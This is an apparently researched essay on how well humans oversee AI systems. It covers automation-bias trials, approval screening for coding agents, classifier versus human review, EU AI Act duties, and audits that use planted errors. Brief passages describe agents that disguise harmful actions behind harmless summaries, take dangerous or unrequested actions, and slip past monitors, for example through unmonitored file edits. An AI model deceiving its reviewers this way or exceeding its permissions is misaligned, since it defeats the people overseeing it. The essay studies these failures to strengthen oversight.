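*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial with people closer to real overseers. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound.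 The other half judged first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Judging first made no overall difference, although Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Because the AI was wrong about every sound in that block and there were only two possible answers, these are also the percentages of AI errors that each group caught.

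The evidence that judging first does harm is weak. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant (p = .037), but the standard deviations for the last block alone give a p-value of about .09. The 95% confidence interval for that block runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than for a harm.

Every physician also went through the blocks in the same order, so the AI became less reliable over time. Physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Fatigue or harder recordings could have caused some of that decline, but two facts count against this. The researchers had piloted the recordings to make the blocks similarly difficult, and physicians who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's advice gave first answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.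 These physicians could still classify the sounds, so their decline came from what they did after seeing the advice. But physicians may also have become more willing to defer over time, and because the order was fixed, the study can't separate that from the effect of the AI's errors.

The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned physicians at random and both groups completed the blocks in the same order. Why the gap appeared in the last block is still unclear. The physicians who judged first may have been more tired of the task, since they had made 60 classifications by then and the others only 30. The last block also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. A trial could separate these causes by varying the order of the blocks and giving one group an AI that stayed 90% accurate throughout.

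A short calculation suggests why a physician might abandon a correct answer. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the following:

- The AI is right and she is wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases
- She is right and the AI is wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of cases

Given what she has been told, the AI should be right in six out of seven of their disagreements, so it is reasonable for her to defer. Judging first shows her the disagreement but gives her no reason to think the AI is wrong. This fits another finding from the trial, that physicians lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI.

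The number of disagreements should have been a warning, though. The same figures predict that this physician would disagree with the AI in about two of every ten cases, but in the last block the physician would have disagreed in about eight of ten. With an AI that worked as advertised, the chance of that is about 1 in 5,500. Yet only six of the 48 physicians mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Software could count the disagreements for them, but only if they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Making this count possible may be a better reason for judging first than any effect on the individual case.

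The AI also has to answer without seeing the overseer's answer first. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, not a significant difference. But when the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, it repeated all three in 48% of exchanges. When it went first, the two lists matched fully in only 3%. A physician who shows the AI her answer may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

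Another arrangement has the person and the AI answer separately and sends disagreements to an arbitrator. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the eye. Compared with having two people read every photograph, the arrangement substantially reduced human reading and was about as accurate in selected settings. The person also doesn't have to decide whether to give in to the AI when they disagree, although the arbitrator is an added expense.

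### Fewer and weightier approvals

People might pay more attention to each decision if they had fewer to make. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 actions in a day, five of them harmful, and a developer who has to approve all 100 catches one of the five. An automatic screen could show her only the 20 actions it rates most suspicious. If she then catches 60% of the harmful actions she sees, she will catch three on average when the 20 include all five, but only 0.6 when they include one. The screen has to pick out more than a third of the harmful actions for her to catch more than she did when she reviewed all 100.

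*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which safety is highest when the reviewer sees some but not all actions. The model assumes that reviewers tire, so it cannot show how much attention real people would regain by reviewing fewer actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people block more unrequested actions when they get fewer approval prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to review every action. For another, an automatic screen let eight requested actions through, leaving ten to review, including all seven unrequested ones. This group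 blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed everything. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that fewer prompts helped. However, the decisions took only about two minutes in total, so fatigue had little time to develop.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first but later recruited more people for this group alone, so the groups may have differed. Some of the unrequested actions were also hardly harmful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight,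 which 88% of the group that reviewed every action allowed.

Overseers can also approve more steps at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing an agent's plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together. The argument for both kinds of review is that an overseer can see where the steps are leading only if she sees them together. But the agent may depart from the plan she approved, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

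### Taking options away

Software can also limit the overseer's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It always left the right action available, except in the final situation, where every action led to a crash.

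Only the group with one option made better decisions than the others. People in that group only had to click, so the improvement came from the AI's filter, which was perfect by design. Cutting six options to two did not help, which is more surprising because a random guess would be right one time in six with six options and half the time with two. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people would probably have avoided those anyway.

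People with one option also felt less responsible for the final crash. They could reject the option, but that did not save the drone, and across all groups people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. When an employer leaves a reviewer with one real answer, the decisions are as accurate as the software, and the reviewer feels less responsible for the result. The experiment did not test whether people would notice if the filter removed the right action and left a wrong one.

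### Evidence that doesn't come from the AI

A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary cannot tell what it leaves out. Asking the AI to explain its recommendation may not help. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which biased AI predictions lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

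Explanations can help overseers when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the page that settles the question would probably help the Medicare reviewer more than a list of reasons for refusal. But if the AI chooses the links, it can miss page forty again. A separate search of the whole file for earlier treatments would give her evidence that doesn't depend on what the AI found.

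Independent evidence also matters when somebody is trying to deceive the overseer. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks in which an agent shows reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Showing reviewers the actual command is a partial defence, since a developer who sees "python3 setup.py" still has to open the script to find out what it does. The main drawback of independent evidence is the time people spend reading it.

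### Making refusal as safe and easy as approval

The Home Office tool prompts officials to explain some rejections but not acceptances, so accepting is quicker. An employer can remove that advantage by requiring the same explanation for either decision, though this remedy is supported by reasoning rather than direct evidence. At one minute per explanation, a reviewer with ninety files a day would spend an hour and a half writing, and would probably start pasting in the same sentence. If the software instead picked a tenth of the files at random and required an explanation for either decision, she would spend nine minutes a day.

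Protecting overseers who refuse recommendations should make them willing to refuse with less certainty of harm. In the earlier model of blame, halving the blame for a mistaken override lowers the certainty an overseer needs from 50% to 33%. Overseers will then catch more harmful recommendations but also reject more sound ones, because protection doesn't make them better at telling the two apart.

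A hospital can promise not to discipline a doctor who overrides an AI, but it can't control how a jury will judge her decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. This recommendation is also untested, but it applies directly to companies that earn a share of the spending their refusals prevent.

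Limiting overseers' workload could plausibly help them catch more harmful recommendations, since people under a strict time limit solved fewer of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not compare workloads, so they don't show how many more errors the experts would have caught with a lighter one.

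The cost is easier to estimate. A reviewer who handles 90 files in an eight-hour day has about five minutes for each. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, the reviewer can handle only 48 files a day, and the employer needs nearly twice as many reviewers. Capping the workload without hiring would leave more patients waiting for letters.

### Choosing, training and rotating people

Employers can select overseers by testing their knowledge of the subject, which should improve sensitivity. But people with that knowledge are expensive, and a pain specialist can't treat patients while reviewing refusals.

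Training in how AI works may not be enough for overseers to catch its bad advice. Bihorac describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Physicians whose AI gave flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got accurate advice on all six. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect physicians from bad advice.

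Practice on planted errors has better support. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not reliably stop people from following wrong advice. Jeremy Wolfe's group had people search cluttered images for tools, and they missed many of the tools when these were rare. In 2007 the group found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target once targets became rare and the feedback stopped.

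Employers can also keep planting errors during ordinary work. Adding five planted cases to a reviewer's ninety daily files would raise the share of harmful recommendations from 2% to about 7% and add roughly 5% more reading. The employer would have to keep planted refusals from reaching real patients. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted case could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

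One argument for rotation and enforced breaks is based on what researchers know about fatigue. A reviewer could move between tasks, or spend some days deciding cases without AI. Those days might also preserve skills that people can lose when they rely on AI, though she would get through fewer files.

New staff first have to acquire the skill. Bihorac describes a Chinese study in which medical students practised with different kinds of AI or none. A week after AI access ended, 24.6% of those who had begun with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students and one difficult case per student. An AI that asks questions might also suit trainee overseers, though the study did not test whether the students became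 better at catching an AI's errors.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover both the overseer and the setting. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to suitable people. Neither article places a legal duty on the individual overseer, but several of their requirements concern what the overseer must know or be able to do.

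| What the Act asks for | Article | Person or setting? |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits and notice anomalies | 14 | Both |
| She can interpret its output correctly | 14 | Both |
| She stays aware of automation bias | 14 | Person |
| She can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | 14 | Setting |
| Two people confirm a match by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | 14 | Setting |
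| The overseer has the necessary competence and training | 26 | Person |
| She has the necessary authority and support | 26 | Setting |
| The deployer monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | 26 | Setting |

The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias has the weakest experimental support. In the European Commission's own study, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as much as a fair one, even after a warning. The requirement that overseers have authority addresses a failure that training cannot fix. For example, Polish managers prohibited changes to an algorithm's results.

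The two articles set no minimum catch rate, limit on workload or rule about how employers should pay overseers. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but a deployer could still appoint a trained reviewer, give her formal authority and hand her ninety files a day. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the frameworks require at each decision.

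The EU has also postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### When a classifier catches more than people do

Efforts to improve human overseers may be misdirected if software is the better check. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the automatic classifier far outperformed people. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier alone would have stopped 937 and using both would have stopped 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. Medical Economics makes a similar case about medicine, citing a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. An organisation with a fixed budget might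 therefore do better to improve its classifier.

For routine commands, this objection is largely right. Anthropic also reports that among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. This is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and the sample included only flagged sessions.

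In Anthropic's experiment, human reviewers' mistakes overlapped with the classifier's. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. The commands it missed apparently tended to look safe to people too. This overlap weakens an argument that defenders of human review often make, that people and machines make different mistakes and so can cover each other's gaps. A person is likely to add more when she has information that the software lacks.

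That happens often with permissions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same classifier, used tasks where the user's aim was clear but what the agent was allowed to touch was not. The classifier missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. A developer who asks an agent to delete old test servers may know that a colleague still needs one of them, even if the agent's records don't mention it.

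Some decisions also need a particular person's authority, however accurate the software is. Only the account holder can decide whether an assistant may spend $25 on a lounge pass. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment needs somebody who can hear her objection, explain the decision and reverse it. These are good reasons to involve people in high-stakes decisions and appeals, but not to make them approve every command. The reasons apply only if the person has a real choice, unlike the people in the drone experiment who were given only one option.

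Anthropic's system keeps some human checks. The company advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the software returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions therefore ends up under manual approval, which did worse in the company's test, although the repeated blocks should make the user more careful.

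The comparison also depends on a good classifier. A classifier that checked Medicare refusals would have to find the letter that the first system missed, and it might fail in the same way if both relied on the same poor scan. Its accuracy could also decline over time, as the heart-sound AI's did without most of the physicians noticing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers can better detect such a decline because they can track the system across many patients, while each physician sees only her own.

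## How can an audit tell a weak overseer from a bad setting?

A hospital that tracks an AI across thousands of patients can see the AI getting worse, but it can't tell from its records why a particular overseer missed the errors. If she has only worked in one setting, either she or the setting could be the cause. An auditor can separate the two by planting cases with known errors, giving the same cases to several overseers, and moving each overseer between settings.

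### Writing and planting the cases

The auditor starts by defining harm narrowly enough for experts to agree on it. For our Medicare reviewer, it could mean signing a wrong refusal when the proof of coverage is somewhere in the file. Several clinicians should judge each planted file separately, with no time limit, and the auditor should discard any file they disagree about. Another clinician should then try to judge each remaining file using only the reviewer's screen. If she can't find the problem, the fault lies with the software, and the auditor shouldn't count a miss against the reviewer.

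Refusals that patients have overturned on appeal make good test cases, once the auditor has changed the names and details. But few patients appeal, so the auditor should also reread a random sample of signed refusals to find errors that nobody contested. The cases should range from fairly easy to hard, because an error that every reviewer catches doesn't help tell them apart.

Planted files have to make up the same share of the work in each setting, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Two planted files in a heavy daily load of 90 and one in a light daily load of 45 are both about 2%. At those rates, a reviewer would need ten working days to see 20 planted files under the heavy load and 20 days under the light one.

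A reviewer's decision about a planted file must not affect anybody. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, approving the dangerous command did not run it. A Medicare contractor could invent patients and have its system block any letters to them. The contractor would also need somebody to answer the phone if a careful reviewer called an invented patient's doctor.

A reviewer who rejected every file would have a perfect catch rate, so the auditor also needs the false rejection rate. Planting good files is a slow way to measure it, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects 3% of good files would make less than one mistake, on average, in 20 planted ones. Having an expert recheck the real files that the reviewer rejected is quicker. A reviewer who reads 880 real files in ten days and rejects 4% of them leaves only about 35 to recheck.

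### Twelve reviewers and two workloads

Suppose 12 reviewers each judge 20 seeded cases on days with 45 files and another 20 on days with 90. No reviewer should see the same case twice, since they might remember the answer. So the auditor writes 40 cases, splits them into sets A and B, and randomly assigns the reviewers to four groups of three.

| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
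| 1 | 45 files a day, set A | 90 files a day, set B |
| 2 | 45 files a day, set B | 90 files a day, set A |
| 3 | 90 files a day, set A | 45 files a day, set B |
| 4 | 90 files a day, set B | 45 files a day, set A |

In this crossed design, every reviewer works in both settings and every case appears in both, so a lower catch rate on 90-file days can't be due to weaker reviewers or harder cases. Half the reviewers start with each workload, so practice, or a change in the AI halfway through, should affect both workloads about equally. If six reviewers had always worked 45-file days and the other six 90-file days, the auditor couldn't have told whether a lower catch rate came from the heavier workload or from weaker reviewers.

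A score from 20 cases is imprecise. If a reviewer's true catch rate is p, the standard error of her score over n cases is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a reviewer's true rate is 50% and she is tested on 20 cases, the standard error of her score is 11 percentage points. She would score 40% or lower about a quarter of the time, and 60% or higher another quarter of the time, so a reviewer who scores 40% and one who scores 60% may be equally good. Even if all 12 reviewers had a true rate of exactly 50%, the lowest score would be about 32% on average. If an employer retrained the lowest scorer, her score would probably rise next time even if the training was useless, because luck that bad seldom repeats.

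The average of all 12 reviewers at one workload comes from 240 answers, so its standard error would be about 3 points if the answers were independent. But six reviewers read each case at each workload, and if a case is hard, they tend to miss it together. Each reviewer's 20 answers are also related, because she brings the same ability to all of them. Suppose true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between reviewers and 20 points between cases. At an average rate of 50%, the answers have a total variance of 2,500 squared points. Reviewers contribute 100 of that and cases 400, which leaves 2,000 for everything else, mostly chance. The standard error of the average is then:

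√(100/12 + 400/40 + 2,000/240) = 5.2 points

More cases would reduce the error from cases and chance, but only more reviewers would reduce the error from differences between reviewers.

The comparison between workloads is more precise than this suggests, because the same people and cases appear under both workloads and their effects largely cancel. The auditor subtracts each reviewer's score on 90-file days from her score on 45-file days and averages the 12 differences. If the differences were due only to chance, one reviewer's difference would have a standard error of 16 points and the average would have one of 4.6, so the average drop would have to be about ten points to be statistically significant. An audit of this size should detect a workload that halves the catch rate, but it could easily miss a drop of five points.

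### How much do the reviewers really differ?

Chance also makes reviewers look more different from one another than they are. Suppose their scores at one workload have a standard deviation of 15 points, after the auditor has adjusted for any difference in difficulty between sets A and B. She can then remove the part that chance would produce:

- Observed variance: 15² = 225
- Variance from having only 20 cases: 2,500/20 = 125
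- Variance from real differences: 225 − 125 = 100, or a standard deviation of 10 points

This treats the cases as equally hard. If they vary as much as in the previous example, 125 is slightly too much to subtract and the real standard deviation is about 11.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Here it is 100/225, or .44. With 100 cases per reviewer, the variance from chance falls to 25 and reliability rises to 100/125, or .80. At two planted files a day, reaching 100 cases would take ten weeks.

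Reliability also shows how far to trust a single score. If reliability is 0.44, the average is 50% and a reviewer scores 30%, the best estimate of her true rate is 50 − 0.44 × 20, or about 41%. The 95% range runs from about 27% to 56%, so she could be better than average.

With only 12 reviewers, the estimate of the spread is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the real standard deviation runs from zero to about 23 points, so the employer couldn't conclude from this audit either that the reviewers were interchangeable or that hiring better ones would make a large difference.

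Airports have enough data to check such formulas. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability rose with the number of tests much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, but it took an average of 125 tests per screener to reach a reliability of .70, and 481 to reach .90.

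Reliability also fell over time. Screeners needed 159 tests for a reliability of .80 in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when 82% of them took fewer. The average detection rate had risen to around 90%, so screeners' scores differed less. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

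### Separating reviewer, setting and case

The auditor can combine all these influences in one equation:

catch rate = average + reviewer + setting + case + (reviewer × setting)

The last term, the interaction, is how much better or worse a reviewer does in a setting than her general ability and the setting's general effect would predict. In the earlier example, Anna caught 80% in a quiet office and 40% in a rushed one, while Ben caught 60% in both. Both reviewers average 60%, so the reviewer term is zero for each. Their average in the rushed office is 50%, so that setting lowers the rate by ten points. Anna does ten points worse than 50% there and Ben does ten points better, so the interaction is −10 for Anna and +10 for Ben. If the letter on page forty is 15 points harder to catch than the average case, Anna's chance of catching it in the rushed office is 60 − 10 − 10 − 15, or 25%.

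Statisticians usually fit this kind of equation to the logarithm of the odds so that it can't predict a catch rate below zero. They can also add a term for the combination of case and setting, because a reviewer may easily find a letter on page forty in ten minutes but almost never in two.

### Acting on the pattern

The results could point to quite different remedies. The catch rates in this table are invented.

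| Pattern | 45 files a day | 90 files a day | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails under load | All near 70% | All near 35% | The workload |
| A few fail everywhere | Ten near 70%, two near 30% | Ten near 65%, two near 25% | The two reviewers' training or duties |
| Some fail only under load | All near 70% | Eight near 65%, four near 30% | Who works the busy days, or how busy they are |
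| Everyone fails everywhere | All near 25% | All near 20% | The software, or the decision to rely on reviewers |

If everyone fails when the workload is heavy, replacing one reviewer will achieve little, because her successor will face the same queue. If two reviewers fail at both workloads, they may lack skill, but this audit varied only the workload, so something else in the setting could be the cause. For example, both may report to a manager who tells them never to overrule the software. Before sending them for training, the employer should check that they have the same instructions, access and authority as their colleagues.

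The employer should be most cautious when some reviewers seem to fail only under load. One reviewer's drop has a standard error of 16 points, so a few of the 12 may seem to fail under load just by chance. She should retest those reviewers with new cases before changing the rota. Using 80 cases per workload instead of 20 would halve the standard error.

False rejections help to show why a workload does harm. Suppose the catch rate falls from 70% to 50% on busy days. If false rejections also fall, from 10% to 3%, reviewers can still tell harmful refusals from sound ones about as well as before (d' stays between 1.8 and 1.9), but they have to be more suspicious before they reject one. This may be because each rejection takes ten minutes of paperwork, which the employer could cut. If false rejections instead rise to 20%, d' falls by more than half, and the reviewers probably need more time or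 better information.

### Quotas, recognisable tests and punishment

If an employer sets a quota for rejections instead of using seeded cases, a reviewer can meet it by rejecting files at random. An external audit cited by EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That high rate is a good reason to test the officers with seeded cases.

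Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Suppose a reviewer recognises 30% of the planted files and catches all of those but only 40% of the rest. Her score will be 58%, although she catches just 40% of real errors. Airport screeners sometimes recognise projected images because they look artificial, and in an earlier study screeners judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic.

Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores thus reflected an ability to find real prohibited items. But screeners did better on projected images than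 in covert tests, so an airport that took a score of 90% to mean that screeners would catch 90% of real items would overestimate its security.

Immediate feedback has a drawback too. When a screener reports something suspicious, the machine tells her whether it was a projected image. If it wasn't, she may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An employer testing AI overseers could avoid this by giving them their results at the end of the week.

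Time logs are a poor substitute for seeded cases, because a file can be open without anyone reading it, and an expert may need less time than a novice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of AI agents. It helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An auditor might have concluded from the time log alone that they had become careless, or from their own accounts that they had improved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

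Punishing people for low scores is unfair when the scores are this noisy. Suppose an employer disciplines anyone who catches seven or fewer of 20 seeded cases. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 50% has a 13% chance of scoring that low in one round of testing and a 43% chance of doing so at least once in four rounds. Reviewers who fear discipline may also warn one another about seeded cases or reject anything doubtful, which would raise their scores without improving their judgment. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least .80 before scores have consequences for an individual. An employer could instead treat a low score on 20 cases as a reason to test the reviewer again.

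### Who already tests overseers?

Aviation regulators have gone furthest. The UK regulates the use of projected images for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on projected images, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the last six months of Buser's data, most screeners had taken too few tests to justify such decisions.

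EU rules also cover the screener's setting. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes a rule that screeners should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how detection changes over time. An airport could find out by randomly assigning screeners to shorter or longer sessions and comparing how many projected weapons they notice.

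Tests of AI overseers are much rarer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research has planted faults to test the automated monitors that check AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers comes closest, but it could not rank individuals.

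Pistillo and colleagues propose that US policymakers set a reporting standard for AI companies. Companies would report the share of planted flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They would also report how often staff override planted bad proposals on decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model. As precedents, Pistillo and colleagues cite the Transportation Security Administration, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and the sanctions US clinical laboratories face if they don't test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

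A single miss rate for monitors and people together would not show which of them missed a flaw. Suppose the monitors send 90 of 100 planted flaws to a reviewer, who catches half of them. The company misses 55 flaws, but ten of those never reached the reviewer, so a better reviewer could not have caught them. Companies would need to report a separate miss rate for each stage.

An audit would also need enough cases. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If 2% of the reviewed transcripts were planted, the whole team would see one a week and take almost two years to reach 100. To go faster, the company would have to plant them more often, which would make errors seem more common than they are, or run separate exercises, which staff might recognise as tests.

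Data protection regulators have mostly suggested tests rather than required them. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and log their overrides. It lists "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer receives deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider. The Dutch regulator suggested similar tests in a 2025 consultation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight and cites projected airport images as one way to keep overseers alert. It also describes a proposal for organisations to publish their test results.

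The randomised trials proposed in The Parliament Magazine would go further. They would be a compulsory part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. If a system were biased and overseers could not prevent the resulting harm, nobody could use it in that form. Since the AI Act sets no minimum catch rate, a regulator would first have to choose one. A trial before release would use fresh overseers and whatever workload the developer chose. To learn how oversight works after a year of backlogs, the regulator would have to repeat the test with staff of the organisation using the system, in their usual workplace.
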